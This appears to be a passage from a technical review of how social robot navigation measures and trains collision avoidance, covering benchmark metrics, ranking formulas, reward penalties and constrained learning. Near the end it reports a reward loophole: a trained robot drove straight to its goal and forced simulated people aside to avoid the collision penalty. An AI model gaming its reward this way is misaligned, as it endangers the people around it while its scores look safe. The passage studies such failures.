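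Kong and colleagues do not specify which distance the RoboSense Challenge uses. If the distance were measured between centres and the radii were those of Social-HM3D, every robot would score close to 100% unless it spent much of its time overlapping people. The entries scored between 86% and 92%, so the distance probably is not measured between centres, or the threshold is not really 0.5 metres.

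Falcon, the system that Gong and colleagues developed, scored 89.6% in their own tests with a threshold of 1.0 metre, and 89.5% as the baseline in the first phase of the competition with a stated threshold of 0.5 metres. If both thresholds were measured the same way, halving the distance should have raised the score. The first may instead be measured between centres and the second between surfaces, which would make them nearly equivalent, since 1.0 metre between centres leaves 0.45 metres between surfaces. Gong and colleagues mention the radii of both the robot and the person when they introduce their threshold, which fits this reading, but neither paper confirms it.

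The choice affects scores a good deal. Suppose a robot with a radius of 0.25 metres drives ten metres in a straight line at one metre per second. Halfway along, it passes a standing person with a radius of 0.30 metres. At the closest point their centres are 0.90 metres apart, which leaves a gap of 0.35 metres. If the threshold corresponds to a distance D between centres, the robot is inside it for

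time inside = 2 × √(D² − 0.90²) / speed

provided that D is larger than 0.90 metres. The table gives this time and the resulting compliance over the ten seconds.

| Threshold | Measured between centres | Measured between surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% (no intrusion possible before contact) | 100% |
| 0.45 m | 100% (no intrusion possible before contact) | 0.87 s inside, 91.3% |
| 0.5 m | 100% (no intrusion possible before contact) | 1.08 s inside, 89.2% |
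| 1.0 m | 0.87 s inside, 91.3% | 2.52 s inside, 74.8% |
| 1.2 m | 1.59 s inside, 84.1% | 3.00 s inside, 70.0% |

The same pass can thus score anywhere from 70% to 100%, depending on the rule. In Neggers and colleagues' passing experiment, which used a slower robot, people were about as comfortable when the robot's centre was 90 centimetres from theirs as at any greater distance tested. Under the strictest rule in the table, the robot nevertheless counts as intruding for almost a third of its drive.

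A robot also scores worse on these measures if it slows down beside people. If the robot in the example halves its speed while it is within 0.5 metres of the person's surface, it spends 2.16 seconds there instead of 1.08, and its compliance falls from 89.2% to 80.5%. Counting the seconds of intrusion per episode likewise favours faster passes, although people are generally less comfortable with them.

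### Minimum distance and time to collision

A benchmark can also record the single closest moment of an episode. Measured between surfaces, the minimum distance is

d_min = the smallest value, over all people and all time steps, of (distance between centres − rᵣ − rₕ)

Vaglio and colleagues measure the minimum distance to a person from the edge of the person's shoe to the edge of the robot. Soualhi and colleagues define it only as the smallest distance to a human. One of their policies had an average minimum distance of 0.16 metres in episodes without a collision, which makes sense only if the distance is measured between surfaces.

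Minimum distance doesn't depend on how long the robot lingers. It also takes no account of movement, so a robot gliding past at 0.35 metres and one that brakes hard at 0.35 metres while heading straight for someone get the same score. Time to collision separates these cases. Let p be the person's position relative to the robot, v the person's velocity relative to the robot, and R the sum of the two radii. If both keep their speed and direction, the discs first touch after

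TTC = ( −p·v − √( (p·v)² − |v|² × (|p|² − R²) ) ) / |v|²

The product p·v is negative when the two discs are getting closer. If p·v is zero or positive, or if the number under the square root is negative, the discs will miss each other and the time to collision is infinite.

Suppose the robot travels at 1.0 metre per second and a person five metres ahead walks straight towards it at 1.2 metres per second. If their combined radius is 0.55 metres, they would touch in 2.02 seconds. If the person walks along a parallel line 0.50 metres to the side, the time to contact is 2.17 seconds. At 0.56 metres to the side, it is infinite, because the discs would pass one centimetre apart.

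A six-centimetre shift thus changes an urgent warning to no warning. Real people do not hold a course that precisely, and measured positions can easily be off by more than six centimetres. Averaging times to collision also requires a rule for infinite values, such as capping them or leaving them out, and the rule can change the result. Time to collision is more useful when a benchmark reports it with minimum distance, since a near miss with an infinite time to collision still has a small minimum distance.

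### What averages over time leave out

A collision is short, so it can have almost no effect on an average over a whole episode. If the robot in the earlier example, which drives for ten seconds at one metre per second, ran straight into a standing person at the end, it would spend only the last half second within the threshold of 0.5 metres between surfaces. Its compliance would be 95%, higher than the 89.2% of the robot that passed the person without contact.

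Gong and colleagues' results show the same weakness in practice. A*, a classic route planner, follows a fixed route and does not react to people. On Social-HM3D, it collided with a person in 53.5% of episodes, compared with 43.0% for Falcon. Yet its personal space compliance was slightly higher, at 90.6% compared with 89.6%. A learned policy that reached its goal in only 20% of episodes had the highest compliance, at 92.9%. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that existing metrics are poorly suited to evaluating a robot that avoids people but rarely reaches its goal.

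Leaving out failed episodes creates another distortion. Soualhi and colleagues calculate their social scores from successful episodes only because, they argue, a collision cuts an episode short and skews the averages. This keeps the two kinds of score separate but removes the episodes in which the robot came closest to people. In their corridor scenario, adding a penalty for high relative speed to one policy's reward raised its collision rate from 27% to 37%, while the share of time the robot spent within 0.45 metres of a person fell from 10.9% to 6.6%. Some of this apparent improvement may come from excluding encounters that ended in a collision.

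A distribution would be more informative than an average. A benchmark could report how many episodes had a minimum distance below 10, 20 and 30 centimetres, counting a collision as a distance of zero. Long drives through empty rooms would then not hide a few dangerous encounters.

### A ranking formula without a collision term

Competitions have to combine several scores into one. Kong and colleagues rank entries in the social navigation track of the RoboSense Challenge by

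Total = 0.4 × SR + 0.3 × SPL + 0.3 × PSC

where SR is the success rate and SPL is success weighted by path length. The organisers report the human collision rate next to the total, but it is not part of the formula.

A collision therefore affects the ranking only if it voids success. Kong and colleagues define success as getting within 0.2 metres of the goal, and their definition does not mention collisions. In their results, success rate and human collision rate never add up to more than 100%, and for the leading entries the sum is between 97% and 99%. These sums are consistent with a rule that a robot that touches someone cannot succeed, but they don't prove it. The one exception in Gong and colleagues' earlier results is A* on Social-MP3D, a companion benchmark, where the two rates add up to 101.8%. Either a robot could occasionally touch someone and still succeed, or that row contains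 an error.

If collisions void success, each collision in a hundred episodes lowers a team's score by 0.4 points for success and up to 0.3 for path efficiency, the same as a timeout. Only the compliance term could distinguish a collision from a timeout, and if people keep walking past a robot that waits in a corner, it may score worse on compliance than one that collides.

Compliance also had little influence on the final ranking. All ten entries in the deciding phase had compliance scores between 85.8% and 86.9%, a spread that accounted for a third of a point in the total score. Their success rates ranged from 54% to 66%, which accounted for almost five points.

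In the final phase, the team SocialDog finished ahead of the team MW, with 68.1 points to 67.5, although it collided with people in 34.2% of episodes and MW in 30.8%. MW had the lowest human collision rate and the highest compliance of any team, but SocialDog reached the goal slightly more often, 63.2% of the time against 62.2%. Subtracting 0.2 times the collision rate from each total would have reversed their order.

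Setting the weights means judging how many arrivals offset one collision, and any formula that combines the two requires that judgement. The organisers' choice may be acceptable for comparing research software, but the total should not be used as a safety ranking, especially when even the winner hit someone in 32.4% of episodes.

### Whose fault a collision was

A person can walk into a robot that is standing still. Counting this collision against the robot seems unfair and may teach it to flee from people instead of waiting for them. Vaglio and colleagues therefore divide collisions with people into active and passive ones.

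A collision is active if the robot is moving faster than 0.1 metres per second and the person is in its "yield zone", a 90-degree sector extending 1.5 metres in front of it. All other collisions with people are passive. In training, the robot loses 50 points for an active collision, 30 for hitting a wall or other obstacle, 9 for running out of time and 3.5 for a passive collision. It therefore loses less by letting someone walk into it than by running out of time.

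The 45-degree boundary misclassifies some collisions. If a robot drives forward and hits a motionless person with the side of its front, more than 45 degrees from its heading, the collision counts as passive. When both are modelled as discs, this applies to any collision in which the person's centre is offset from the robot's path by more than 71% of the combined radius. With radii of 0.25 and 0.30 metres, the robot would bear little blame under this rule for a collision at any offset between 0.39 and 0.55 metres. A collision also counts as passive if the robot stops abruptly in front of a walker, although it may have left the person no time to react.

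Vaglio and colleagues' active collision rate includes collisions with walls and other static obstacles, so it is not a rate of collisions with people. They also report a yielding score, the share of time that the robot is almost stationary when somebody is in the yield zone, so a robot that freezes near people scores well. One older planner had the best yielding score, 64.5%, but ran out of time in 20.1% of episodes, and Vaglio and colleagues suspect that freezing explains part of its score.

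Active and passive collisions cover only encounters that end in contact, but people often prevent a collision by stepping aside. *Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025) proposes two measures that show who did the avoiding. The Responsibility score is the share of a developing conflict that one side resolved by changing speed or direction, so a high score indicates credit rather than blame.

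The calculation starts from the closest distance that robot and person would reach if both carried on as they were:

predicted closest distance = |p × v| / |v|

Here p and v are again the relative position and velocity, and p × v is their cross product. Probst and colleagues turn this distance into a conflict potential:

conflict potential = max(0, 1 − predicted closest distance / (rᵣ + rₕ))

The potential is 1 on a direct collision course and 0 if the two would just miss each other. Probst and colleagues calculate the conflict at a given moment by multiplying this potential by a weight. People far apart have no reason to react yet, so the weight rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the last twelve seconds before the closest encounter.

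Responsibility and Engagement compare the actual conflict at each time step with what it would have been if one side had kept its previous velocity. Suppose the combined radius is 0.55 metres and the predicted closest distance is 0.11 metres, so the conflict potential is 0.8. Six seconds before the closest encounter, when the weight is 0.5, the robot turns and the predicted distance grows to 0.44 metres. The potential falls to 0.2, and the conflict, which is the potential times the weight, falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The robot gets credit for the reduction of 0.3. A side's Responsibility is the sum of its reductions divided by the total conflict that built up during the encounter. Engagement is the same ratio for increases in conflict.

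Probst and colleagues tested the measures in simulated encounters between a robot and a person they call Alice. When the two approached head-on and only Alice gave way, she had 100% of the Responsibility. When both followed the same avoidance rule, each had 50%. When neither gave way, they collided, and the formula attributed 100% to the passage of time. In a crossing where both gave way, the robot swerved by up to 83 centimetres and had 44% of the Responsibility, while Alice swerved by 43 centimetres, slowed down and had 56%. The measure thus combines swerving and braking on one scale, unlike minimum distance or path length.

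A high score for a person can mean different things. Probst and colleagues point out that if a robot comes up behind Alice and she has to jump aside, her score of 100% means the robot behaved unacceptably. If the robot overtakes her and does all the avoiding, her score of zero is appropriate, because she can't be expected to notice the robot.

The method treats any change of course as a response to the other side, so a person who turns off into a shop may get credit for avoiding the robot. The scores are also shares, so a trivial conflict can produce the same split as a serious one. If the two discs are on course to miss each other by any margin, the method sets the conflict to zero, even if the pass is uncomfortable. Probst and colleagues gave each disc a radius of 0.5 metres, which is larger than that of a typical body, so the calculation includes some personal space.

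Responsibility is most useful next to a collision rate. Two robots may both have no collisions, one because it gives way and the other because everybody gets out of its way, but their Responsibility scores would be far apart. This matters especially in simulation, because simulated people who always step aside can make a careless robot look safe.

### Real walkers judged by the same rules

A definition of collision should register few collisions when people walk through a crowd without bumping into anyone. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* checks this by moving the robot's footprint along the path of the person who filmed each video and applying its usual rules.

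The recorded walkers passed the collision criteria in only 72% of 2,155 episodes. The footprint touched a pedestrian in 21% of episodes and hit a static obstacle in another 7%. The trained robot touched pedestrians in 3.7% of the same episodes.

The people filming are very unlikely to have bumped into someone in one out of every five clips. Their paths should have been the easiest to follow safely, because the passers-by in the videos had adjusted to a person walking there. Most of the recorded "collisions" must therefore come from how the simulator represents people and defines contact. The paper does not explain the result, but there are three likely reasons.

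One is the robot's size. The rectangle is longer than a person is deep, so a walker who follows close behind somebody in a queue or dense crowd would register a collision. But the rectangle adds only 10 centimetres in front, 18 at the corners and nothing at the sides compared with a person-sized disc of 0.25 metres. It adds more at the sides when the person filming turns the camera towards a shop window, because the simulator uses the camera's direction as the robot's and turns the rectangle with it.

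The recorded positions can also be wrong. The software estimates distances from ordinary single-lens video and locates each person from their outline in the image. If it loses track of someone, it extends their track at the same speed for up to eight frames, or 0.8 seconds. At 1.3 metres per second that is about a metre, so a pedestrian who has stopped or turned can be wrongly recorded as being in the walker's path.

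The static collisions support this explanation. They occur only when at least roughly a fifth of the footprint lies on ground that the software rates as almost impassable. People cannot walk through solid obstacles, so these cases probably reflect either mistakes in the map or ground that a person can cross but the software rules out, such as a kerb or flower bed.

People may also really pass that close, since the paper describes brief, close passes without contact as common in the videos. Pedestrians in a crowd turn their shoulders to pass each other with a few centimetres to spare, which a disc of fixed radius cannot represent. The simulator therefore registers such passes as collisions, even though two real people would notice nothing unusual.

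It's unclear from the 72% how much each of these contributes. Repeating the test with a person-sized footprint would isolate the effect of the robot's shape. Watching a sample of the 450 clips and noting how close the people really came would separate tracking errors from tight but harmless passes.

Until then, the 3.7% is best read as a score under one rule, not as an estimate of how often the robot would bump into people on a street. It also does not show that the robot is safer than a human walker, because the robot was trained to satisfy this rule, while the people in the videos only had to avoid one another. The same researchers used yet another rule when they tested a physical robot, counting a trial as a failure if the robot came within 0.3 metres of a pedestrian.

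## Rewards and other training signals that teach avoidance

The rule that defines a collision in a benchmark usually also determines when a robot loses reward during training. Other ways to teach avoidance include making the network predict where people will go, blocking dangerous commands, and having the robot copy recorded human movement.

### Penalties for contact

The simplest signal is a one-off penalty:

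r_coll = −β if the robot touches a person, and 0 otherwise

The designer chooses the weight β. Although the robot receives the penalty only on contact, the penalty also discourages the earlier commands that led to it. The discount factor weakens this effect. At ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 5 is discounted to 4.1 for a command given two seconds before the collision.

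Ending the episode when the robot touches a person also acts as a penalty, because the robot loses any reward it would have gained afterwards. *Exploiting Proximity-Aware Tasks for Embodied Social Navigation* (Cancelli, Campari and colleagues, 2022) uses no other penalty for touching a person. Its robot gains one point for every metre it gets closer to its goal and ten for arriving. It loses 0.002 points per step, and another 0.02 for bumping into an object or rolling backwards. If it touches a person five metres from its goal, it misses out on the 15 points it would have gained by getting there.

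The person-following task in Habitat 3.0 works in a similar way. The robot earns two points for every step it spends one to two metres from the person, and there is no separate collision penalty. Touching the person ends the episode, so the robot loses a lot of reward only if it was following well. The robot that Puig and colleagues trained still ended about half of its episodes this way. A robot controlled by a hand-written rule with a full map of the building did too, so the reward can't be the only cause.

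An explicit penalty stays the same size throughout training. *OpenSocInt* (Sanchez, Reinke and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of 500 points in its open-source simulator. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of half a point to train JESSI, which steers a wheeled robot directly from laser scans.

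| Source | Reaching the goal | Touching a person | Each step | Being close to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* | +5 | −5 | −0.01 | no penalty in the main version |
| Sanchez and colleagues | +500 | −500 | −5 | −100 × a repulsion force |
| Van Der Meer and colleagues | +1 | −0.5 | none | up to −0.025 per step |
| Soualhi and colleagues | +10 | −10 | none | −15 × the increase in a crowding cost |
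| Cancelli and colleagues | +10 | no penalty, but the episode ends | −0.002 | none |

Sanchez and colleagues describe the step term in OpenSocInt as a penalty, but the formula as written gives a bonus of five points.

Only the ratios between these numbers matter, since multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged. In OpenSocInt, the difference in reward between arriving and colliding equals the penalty for waiting 200 steps, compared with 1,000 steps for the robot trained on internet videos and 5,000 for Cancelli and colleagues' robot. The comparison is rough because the steps may differ in length, but the reward without a collision penalty can penalize waiting the least relative to hitting someone.

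### How a reward prices a collision

The calculation below uses the rewards in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* to work out how much collision risk they make worthwhile. It is an illustration, not a result from the paper, and it leaves out small penalties for reversing and for abrupt turns. Besides the rewards in the table, the robot earns 0.5 points per metre of progress, and it takes ten steps per second.

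Suppose the robot is five metres from its goal and a person is about to cross in front of it. It can drive on and risk an immediate collision, or wait two seconds until the way is clear.

Without discounting, waiting costs 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 points. A collision costs 12.5 points: the penalty of 5, the lost 5 for arriving and the lost 2.5 for progress. Waiting therefore pays if the risk is above

0.2 / 12.5 = 1.6%

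The robot actually trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. At its average speed of 1.28 metres per second, it would take 39 steps to arrive. Discounted, the progress minus the step costs is worth 1.75 points and the arrival 3.38, which makes 5.13 in total. If the robot waits first, all of this comes 20 steps later and shrinks to 82% of its value. After subtracting 0.18 for the waiting steps, 4.01 points remain. Waiting thus costs 1.12 points, and a collision costs 5.13 + 5 = 10.13. The break-even risk becomes

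1.12 / 10.13 = 11%

| Waiting time | Break-even risk without discounting | With a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 2 seconds | 1.6% | 11% |
| 4 seconds | 3.2% | 20% |

A policy that maximised this reward would accept a 10% chance of hitting somebody to save two seconds. More than four-fifths of the reward lost by waiting comes from the discount factor, which designers usually choose to make learning stable rather than to express how bad a collision is. Reducing the risk the policy would accept to save two seconds to 1% would require raising the collision penalty from 5 points to about 106.

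The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a step. The TASC simulator uses a higher discount factor, 0.995, but takes sixty steps per second, so a two-second delay reduces the value of later rewards by 45%, compared with 18% here.

Real choices are less stark, because a robot can usually slow down a little or steer around someone. Training doesn't find the perfect policy either. Still, the video-trained robot's average speed of 1.28 metres per second is almost its maximum of 1.3, so it must avoid people mainly by steering. This is what one would expect when waiting greatly reduces the total reward.

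### Penalties for closeness and for blocking the way

As a robot improves, it touches people less often and gets fewer chances to learn from contact. A proximity penalty gives it a training signal before contact occurs, and how the penalty changes with distance determines what the robot learns.

JESSI's penalty starts when the gap between the surfaces of robot and person falls below 0.2 metres:

r_prox = −(0.2 − d) × Δt / 2

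Here d is the gap in metres and Δt is the length of a step, 0.25 seconds. A robot driving ten centimetres from somebody loses 0.05 points per second, so in ten seconds it loses as much as it would for a collision. The penalty applies only within 20 centimetres, little more than half the gap that Neggers and colleagues' volunteers found comfortable, so it teaches the robot not to brush past people but doesn't teach it to keep a comfortable distance.

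In Falcon, Gong and colleagues use a much wider zone. The penalty adds up the following amount for every person less than two metres away:

β_prox × exp(−d)

Here d is the straight-line distance between the positions of the robot and the person. The penalty is 0.14 β_prox at two metres, 0.37 β_prox at one metre and 0.58 β_prox at contact, so it is only about four times as large when the robot touches a person as when it is two metres away. Three people at just under two metres add up to a larger penalty than one person at one metre, which can push the robot away from a distant group and towards a single person. Falcon also has a separate collision penalty.

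A person can also object to a robot that is far away but in their path. Falcon therefore penalises the robot for being where a person is about to walk:

r_traj = the sum, over all people and the next H steps, of β_traj / (j + 1) if robot and person would be within 0.05 metres of each other j steps from now

An overlap one step ahead counts for half of β_traj, and an overlap four steps ahead for a fifth. The limit is only five centimetres, whereas Falcon's robot and a person collide when their centres are 55 centimetres apart. Many collision courses therefore never trigger this penalty, which applies only when the robot's path runs almost exactly through the person's.

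Both penalties switch off when the robot is within two metres of its goal. Otherwise a person standing near the goal could keep the robot from ever finishing. The drawback is that the robot gets no penalty for crowding people during the last two metres.

### Learning to predict people

A penalty lowers the reward after a mistake but does not identify the information the network failed to use. An auxiliary task is an extra prediction that the network makes during training, for which the simulator supplies the right answer. The network makes this prediction from the same internal memory that it uses to steer, so improving the prediction also changes what that memory holds. The designer removes the extra outputs after training.

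Falcon has three such tasks: counting the people in the scene, locating them, and predicting their paths over the next few steps. For the last two, the error is the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions. Training minimises a weighted sum:

L_total = β_main × L_main + β_aux × (L_count + L_pos + L_traj)

L_main is the reinforcement learning part, which contains the reward and penalties. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of each signal by training versions of the robot with different combinations of signals.

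| Training signals | Success rate | Human collision rate | Personal space compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither penalties nor tasks | 40.9% | 53.5% | 90.8% |
| Penalties only | 51.2% | 48.1% | 90.4% |
| Counting people only | 51.4% | 46.5% | 90.5% |
| Locating people only | 53.2% | 44.1% | 90.1% |
| Predicting paths only | 54.0% | 43.9% | 89.5% |
| All three tasks | 53.6% | 44.9% | 89.3% |
| All three tasks and penalties | 55.2% | 43.0% | 89.6% |

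Even training Falcon to count people reduced collisions more than the penalties did. Falcon sees only a depth image, in which a person is one shape among many, so difficulty recognising people probably caused more collisions than a weak incentive to avoid them. The penalties did not improve personal space compliance, although one of them directly targets closeness.

The gains over the first row may be overstated. Gong and colleagues describe that version as trained solely for ordinary point-to-point navigation, so some of the improvement in the other rows could come simply from practising among people. Comparisons between the other rows avoid this problem, but several of the gaps are small. The full system's collision rate varied by about one point between training runs, as much as the difference between the full system and the version that uses path prediction alone.

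Cancelli and colleagues found similar benefits without changing the reward. One of their tasks is to predict a risk value for the next few steps:

risk = 1 − (distance to the nearest person) / D, limited to between 0 and 1

D is the distance beyond which the risk is zero. A second task, the "proximity compass", divides the area around the robot into sectors and predicts a risk for each over a longer range. In a set of large scanned buildings, the two tasks together reduced the human collision rate from 29.2% to 21.7%. General tasks that used no information about people, such as inferring the robot's last movement, reduced it to 24.8%, so much of the gain there may come from extra practice of any kind. In a second set of smaller buildings, the general tasks hardly helped (23.8% to 23.4%), while the tasks about people reduced the rate to 20.5%.

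The choice of task also affected the robot's behavior. With the risk task alone, it had 188 close encounters in 500 episodes, but it touched the person in 26% of the encounters in which it was following someone. With the compass task alone, it had 279 close encounters and handled them better. The robot apparently learned to stay away from people from the short-range risk signal and to get past them from the long-range compass signal.

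In *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception*, Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added a task to Falcon in which the robot learns to predict a risk score for each person. The target score is 1 for anyone closer than two metres, falls steadily to 0 at four metres and stays at 0 beyond that. They argue that penalties give the robot a signal only once it is too close, whereas a risk score gives it one at every step. But the score is the same at 1.9 metres as at 0.6 metres, so it does not distinguish the distances at which collisions happen from safer ones.

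Their entry came second in the RoboSense Challenge and collided with people in 33.0% of episodes, compared with 39.2% for the original Falcon. Xiao and colleagues did not test the system without the risk task, and they trained it for about 75 million steps, while Gong and colleagues used 10 million. The longer training could therefore account for the whole improvement.

Van Der Meer and colleagues trained JESSI, which has one part that detects people and another that steers, in three ways. In the first version the reward could alter both parts. In the second it could alter only the steering, while the detector kept learning from labels from the simulator. In the third the detector stayed fixed. The robot stayed more than half a metre from everyone for 90.1% of the time in the first version, 88.2% in the second and 87.9% in the third. Success rates rose across the three versions, from 94.2%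 to 95.1%. Letting the reward alter the detector therefore seems to help the robot keep its distance, but only slightly.

### Why proximity penalties help in one simulator and harm in another

*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* compares two versions of its robot that differ only in a proximity penalty. The penalty is 0.1 points for each step within 0.45 metres of a pedestrian and shrinks steadily to zero at 1.2 metres. With the penalty, the success rate fell from 91.4% to 85.0% and the share of episodes with a pedestrian collision rose from 4.4% to 11.5%. Even the time spent within 1.2 metres of people rose, from 0.19 to 0.42 seconds per episode.

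Excessive caution does not explain this result. A timid robot would run out of time more often, but the share of episodes left over for timeouts fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. The penalty may instead have discouraged the robot from stopping near people. It loses two points for waiting two seconds within 0.45 metres of a passer-by, ten times what it normally loses by waiting, so it scores better by hurrying past. The replayed pedestrians cannot step aside if the robot misjudges the gap. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Its confidence intervals also account only for random variation in the test episodes, not in training, so another training run could turn out differently.

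Soualhi and colleagues (August 2026) report the opposite effect with a more elaborate signal. They surround each person with a cost that depends on the distance d:

φ(d) = the sum, over four zones, of A × exp(−(d − μ)² / 2σ²)

The zones follow Hall's, and each has its own weight A, radius μ and width σ. With their settings, the cost is 0.62 at the person's centre, 0.42 at 0.45 metres, 0.22 at one metre and 0.06 at two. They add up these costs for everyone the robot detects, compress the total to a value below one, and average it over a disc with a radius of five metres around the robot. The reward depends on how this average, C, changes from one step to the next:

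r_prox = −15 × (C_now − C_before)

The robot loses reward when it approaches people and regains it when it moves away. It loses nothing while waiting beside a standing person, because C does not change. If it hits someone, the episode ends before it can regain the lost reward, so the signal increases the total penalty for a collision.

Soualhi and colleagues trained two existing navigation systems, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, with this reward and three alternatives. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision.

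| Social reward | AttnGraph, crossing paths | MultiSoc, crossing paths | AttnGraph, corridor | MultiSoc, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 11% | 27% | 38% |
| Based on distance | 16% | 16% | 31% | 33% |
| Based on relative speed | 13% | 13% | 37% | 19% |
| Based on changes in C | 12% | 10% | 23% | 20% |

The distance-based reward, which comes from earlier work, increased collisions in three of the four comparisons. This fits the result from the internet videos, though outcomes varied by up to nine points between training runs. The new reward reduced collisions in all four, but by only one point in each comparison with crossing paths. The only large reduction was for MultiSoc in the corridor, where the reward based on relative speed did just as well.

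The average C in the new reward measures how crowded the area is more than the distance to the nearest person, because a point one metre from the robot has a weight of 0.96 and a point two metres away still has 0.84. Soualhi and colleagues observe that robots trained with this reward took wide arcs around the edge of the crowd. A robot can do this in an open simulated space, but often not on a narrow pavement.

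Other differences between the experiments could matter too. The video-trained robot has to turn before it can move to the side, while Soualhi and colleagues' robot can move sideways directly. Their systems also collided far more often to begin with, which left more room for improvement. They tried several weights for the new reward and found that large ones lowered the success rate. The video experiment includes results for only one penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have done no harm. Training the same robot with each reward in each simulator would separate the effect of the reward formula from that of the surroundings.

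Copying human preferences more closely does not necessarily improve the training signal either. People are less comfortable with a robot behind them than in front, so Soualhi and colleagues also tried zones that pointed in each person's direction of movement. With these zones, AttnGraph spent 11.7% of its time within 0.45 metres of somebody, compared with 6.6% with round zones. It also did not learn to treat front and back differently. Soualhi and colleagues suggest that the penalty from a lopsided zone is harder to learn from because it changes abruptly whenever a pedestrian turns.

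### Limits instead of prices

With any penalty, a robot can still earn more by taking a risk if the reward for speed is high enough. Soualhi and colleagues acknowledge that their own reward encourages good behaviour without guaranteeing it, and suggest constrained reinforcement learning as the next step. This method keeps safety apart from the reward by giving the robot a separate cost c, for example 1 for each contact and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy with

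the largest expected total of r, provided that the expected total of c is at most b

The designer chooses the budget b, such as one contact in a thousand episodes. A common way to solve the problem is to train on r − λc and adjust the multiplier λ as training goes on:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − b))

If the robot collides too often, λ rises and the penalty for collisions increases. If it stays within the limit, λ falls. The factor η sets how quickly λ changes. The designer no longer has to guess whether the penalty for a collision should be 5 points or 106, because training adjusts it to produce the chosen collision rate.

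Soualhi and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Zhu, Xue and Zhang that builds changing distance limits into training to avoid both unsafe and overly timid behaviour. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) combines constrained learning with estimates of the uncertainty in pedestrians' predicted paths.

The budget limits only the average over simulated episodes, so individual encounters can still go badly, and the rate may be different among real people. Small budgets are also hard to check. After 3,000 episodes without a contact, one can be only about 95% sure that the robot's true contact rate is below one in a thousand.

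A stricter approach removes dangerous commands before the robot can carry them out. JESSI uses the latest laser scan to limit the robot's speeds and turning rates so that its next position doesn't overlap anything the scanner has detected. Van Der Meer and colleagues added the same limit to a simpler network that steers directly from the scans. Collisions with static obstacles fell from 12.6% to 1.5% of episodes, while timeouts rose from 0.9% to 5.4%. They also changed how the network represents commands, so the limit may not be the only reason collisions fell.

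The rate of collisions with people was 0.2% in both versions. The limit treats everything as stationary, but a person walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 30 centimetres in one quarter-second time step. Avoiding collisions with moving people requires an estimate of where they could be by the time the robot has stopped, as in the separation formula of ISO/TS 15066.

### Copying human movement

In imitation learning, the robot needs no reward. The network receives recorded situations and adjusts its commands to match what a person did, usually by minimising

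the average of |command of the network − movement of the person|²

In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, a robot trained this way on the movements of the people filming reached its goal in 55.3% of episodes and hit a pedestrian in 32.1%. With reinforcement learning in the same scenes, it reached its goal in 91.4% of episodes.

A small error takes an imitating robot off the recorded path and into a situation for which it has no example, where it is likely to make a larger error. Reinforcement learning lets the robot make such mistakes and learn to recover. The comparison is also unfair to imitation, because the recorded walkers followed the simulator's collision rules in only 72% of episodes, so a perfect copy of their movements would have scored no better.

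Imitation can also prepare a robot for reinforcement learning. JESSI first copies another navigation program for about ten minutes, so that it already moves towards the goal when it begins about seven hours of training with rewards. Imitating human movements first did not help the video-trained robot. Its success rate was 90.0%, and it spent 0.45 seconds per episode within 1.2 metres of people, compared with 0.19 seconds without the imitation stage. It may have learned to pass close to people from the recordings, in which people often do the same.

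Kabir and Mysorewala also describe a system that uses generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from human ones, and the robot earns reward for movements that this network classifies as human. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the recorded behaviour would have been the best choice, then trains the robot on that reward. Both methods let the robot practise beyond the recorded paths, but they still take human walking as the model, and a 60-kilogram robot on wheels cannot turn its shoulders in a tight gap or exchange a glance with someone coming the other way.

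### Rewards learned from preferences

Few people could say how many points a close pass should cost, but most can say which of two passes they would rather experience. Preference learning uses such choices. People compare pairs of recorded drives, A and B, and a network learns a score R for each drive so that

probability that people prefer A = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A. The learned score then replaces the hand-written reward or is added to it.

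A reward learned from human preferences could capture problems that distance formulas miss, such as awkward hesitation by a robot that keeps well clear of people. Kabir and Mysorewala note that a 2025 review of service robots highlights preference learning as an emerging direction, and NaviSTAR, a 2023 system cited by Soualhi and colleagues, already uses it. The controlled comparisons by Gong, Cancelli, Soualhi and their colleagues don't include such a reward, so we can't tell from them whether it would reduce collisions.

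The method also has a safety weakness. People judge what they see in the clips, and a well-trained robot rarely collides, so the learned score would reflect driving style much more than contact. The robot would still need a separate collision penalty or limit. Somebody watching a video may also judge a close pass differently from the person standing in the corridor.

### When the robot finds a loophole

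A robot may earn a high reward in ways its designer did not intend. In early experiments with OpenSocInt, the simulated people kept their distance from the robot as they did from one another. The robot learned to exploit this by driving straight to its goal and forcing people to move aside. It never touched them, so it avoided the collision penalty. Sanchez and colleagues solved the problem by making the simulated people ignore the robot.

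Van Der Meer and colleagues likewise hid the robot from the simulated people during training, so it had to do all the avoiding itself. They made it visible to them in the tests, so the tests were easier than the training.

The learning algorithm can matter as much as the reward. Sanchez and colleagues trained robots with four standard algorithms on identical rewards. Robots trained with soft actor-critic soon reached the goal in most episodes with few collisions. Those trained with advantage actor-critic learned to avoid people but never went to the goal. Their collision rate fell to zero, while nearly every episode ran out of time. They had probably learned to associate people with penalties before they discovered the reward for reaching the goal.

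## Results in simulated benchmarks, and how they depend on the simulated people

Published rates of collision with humans range from 0.2% to more than 50% of episodes. Some of this spread comes from some robots being better than others, but the benchmarks also differ in how crowded their rooms are and in whether the simulated people make way for the robot.

### Scores since 2023

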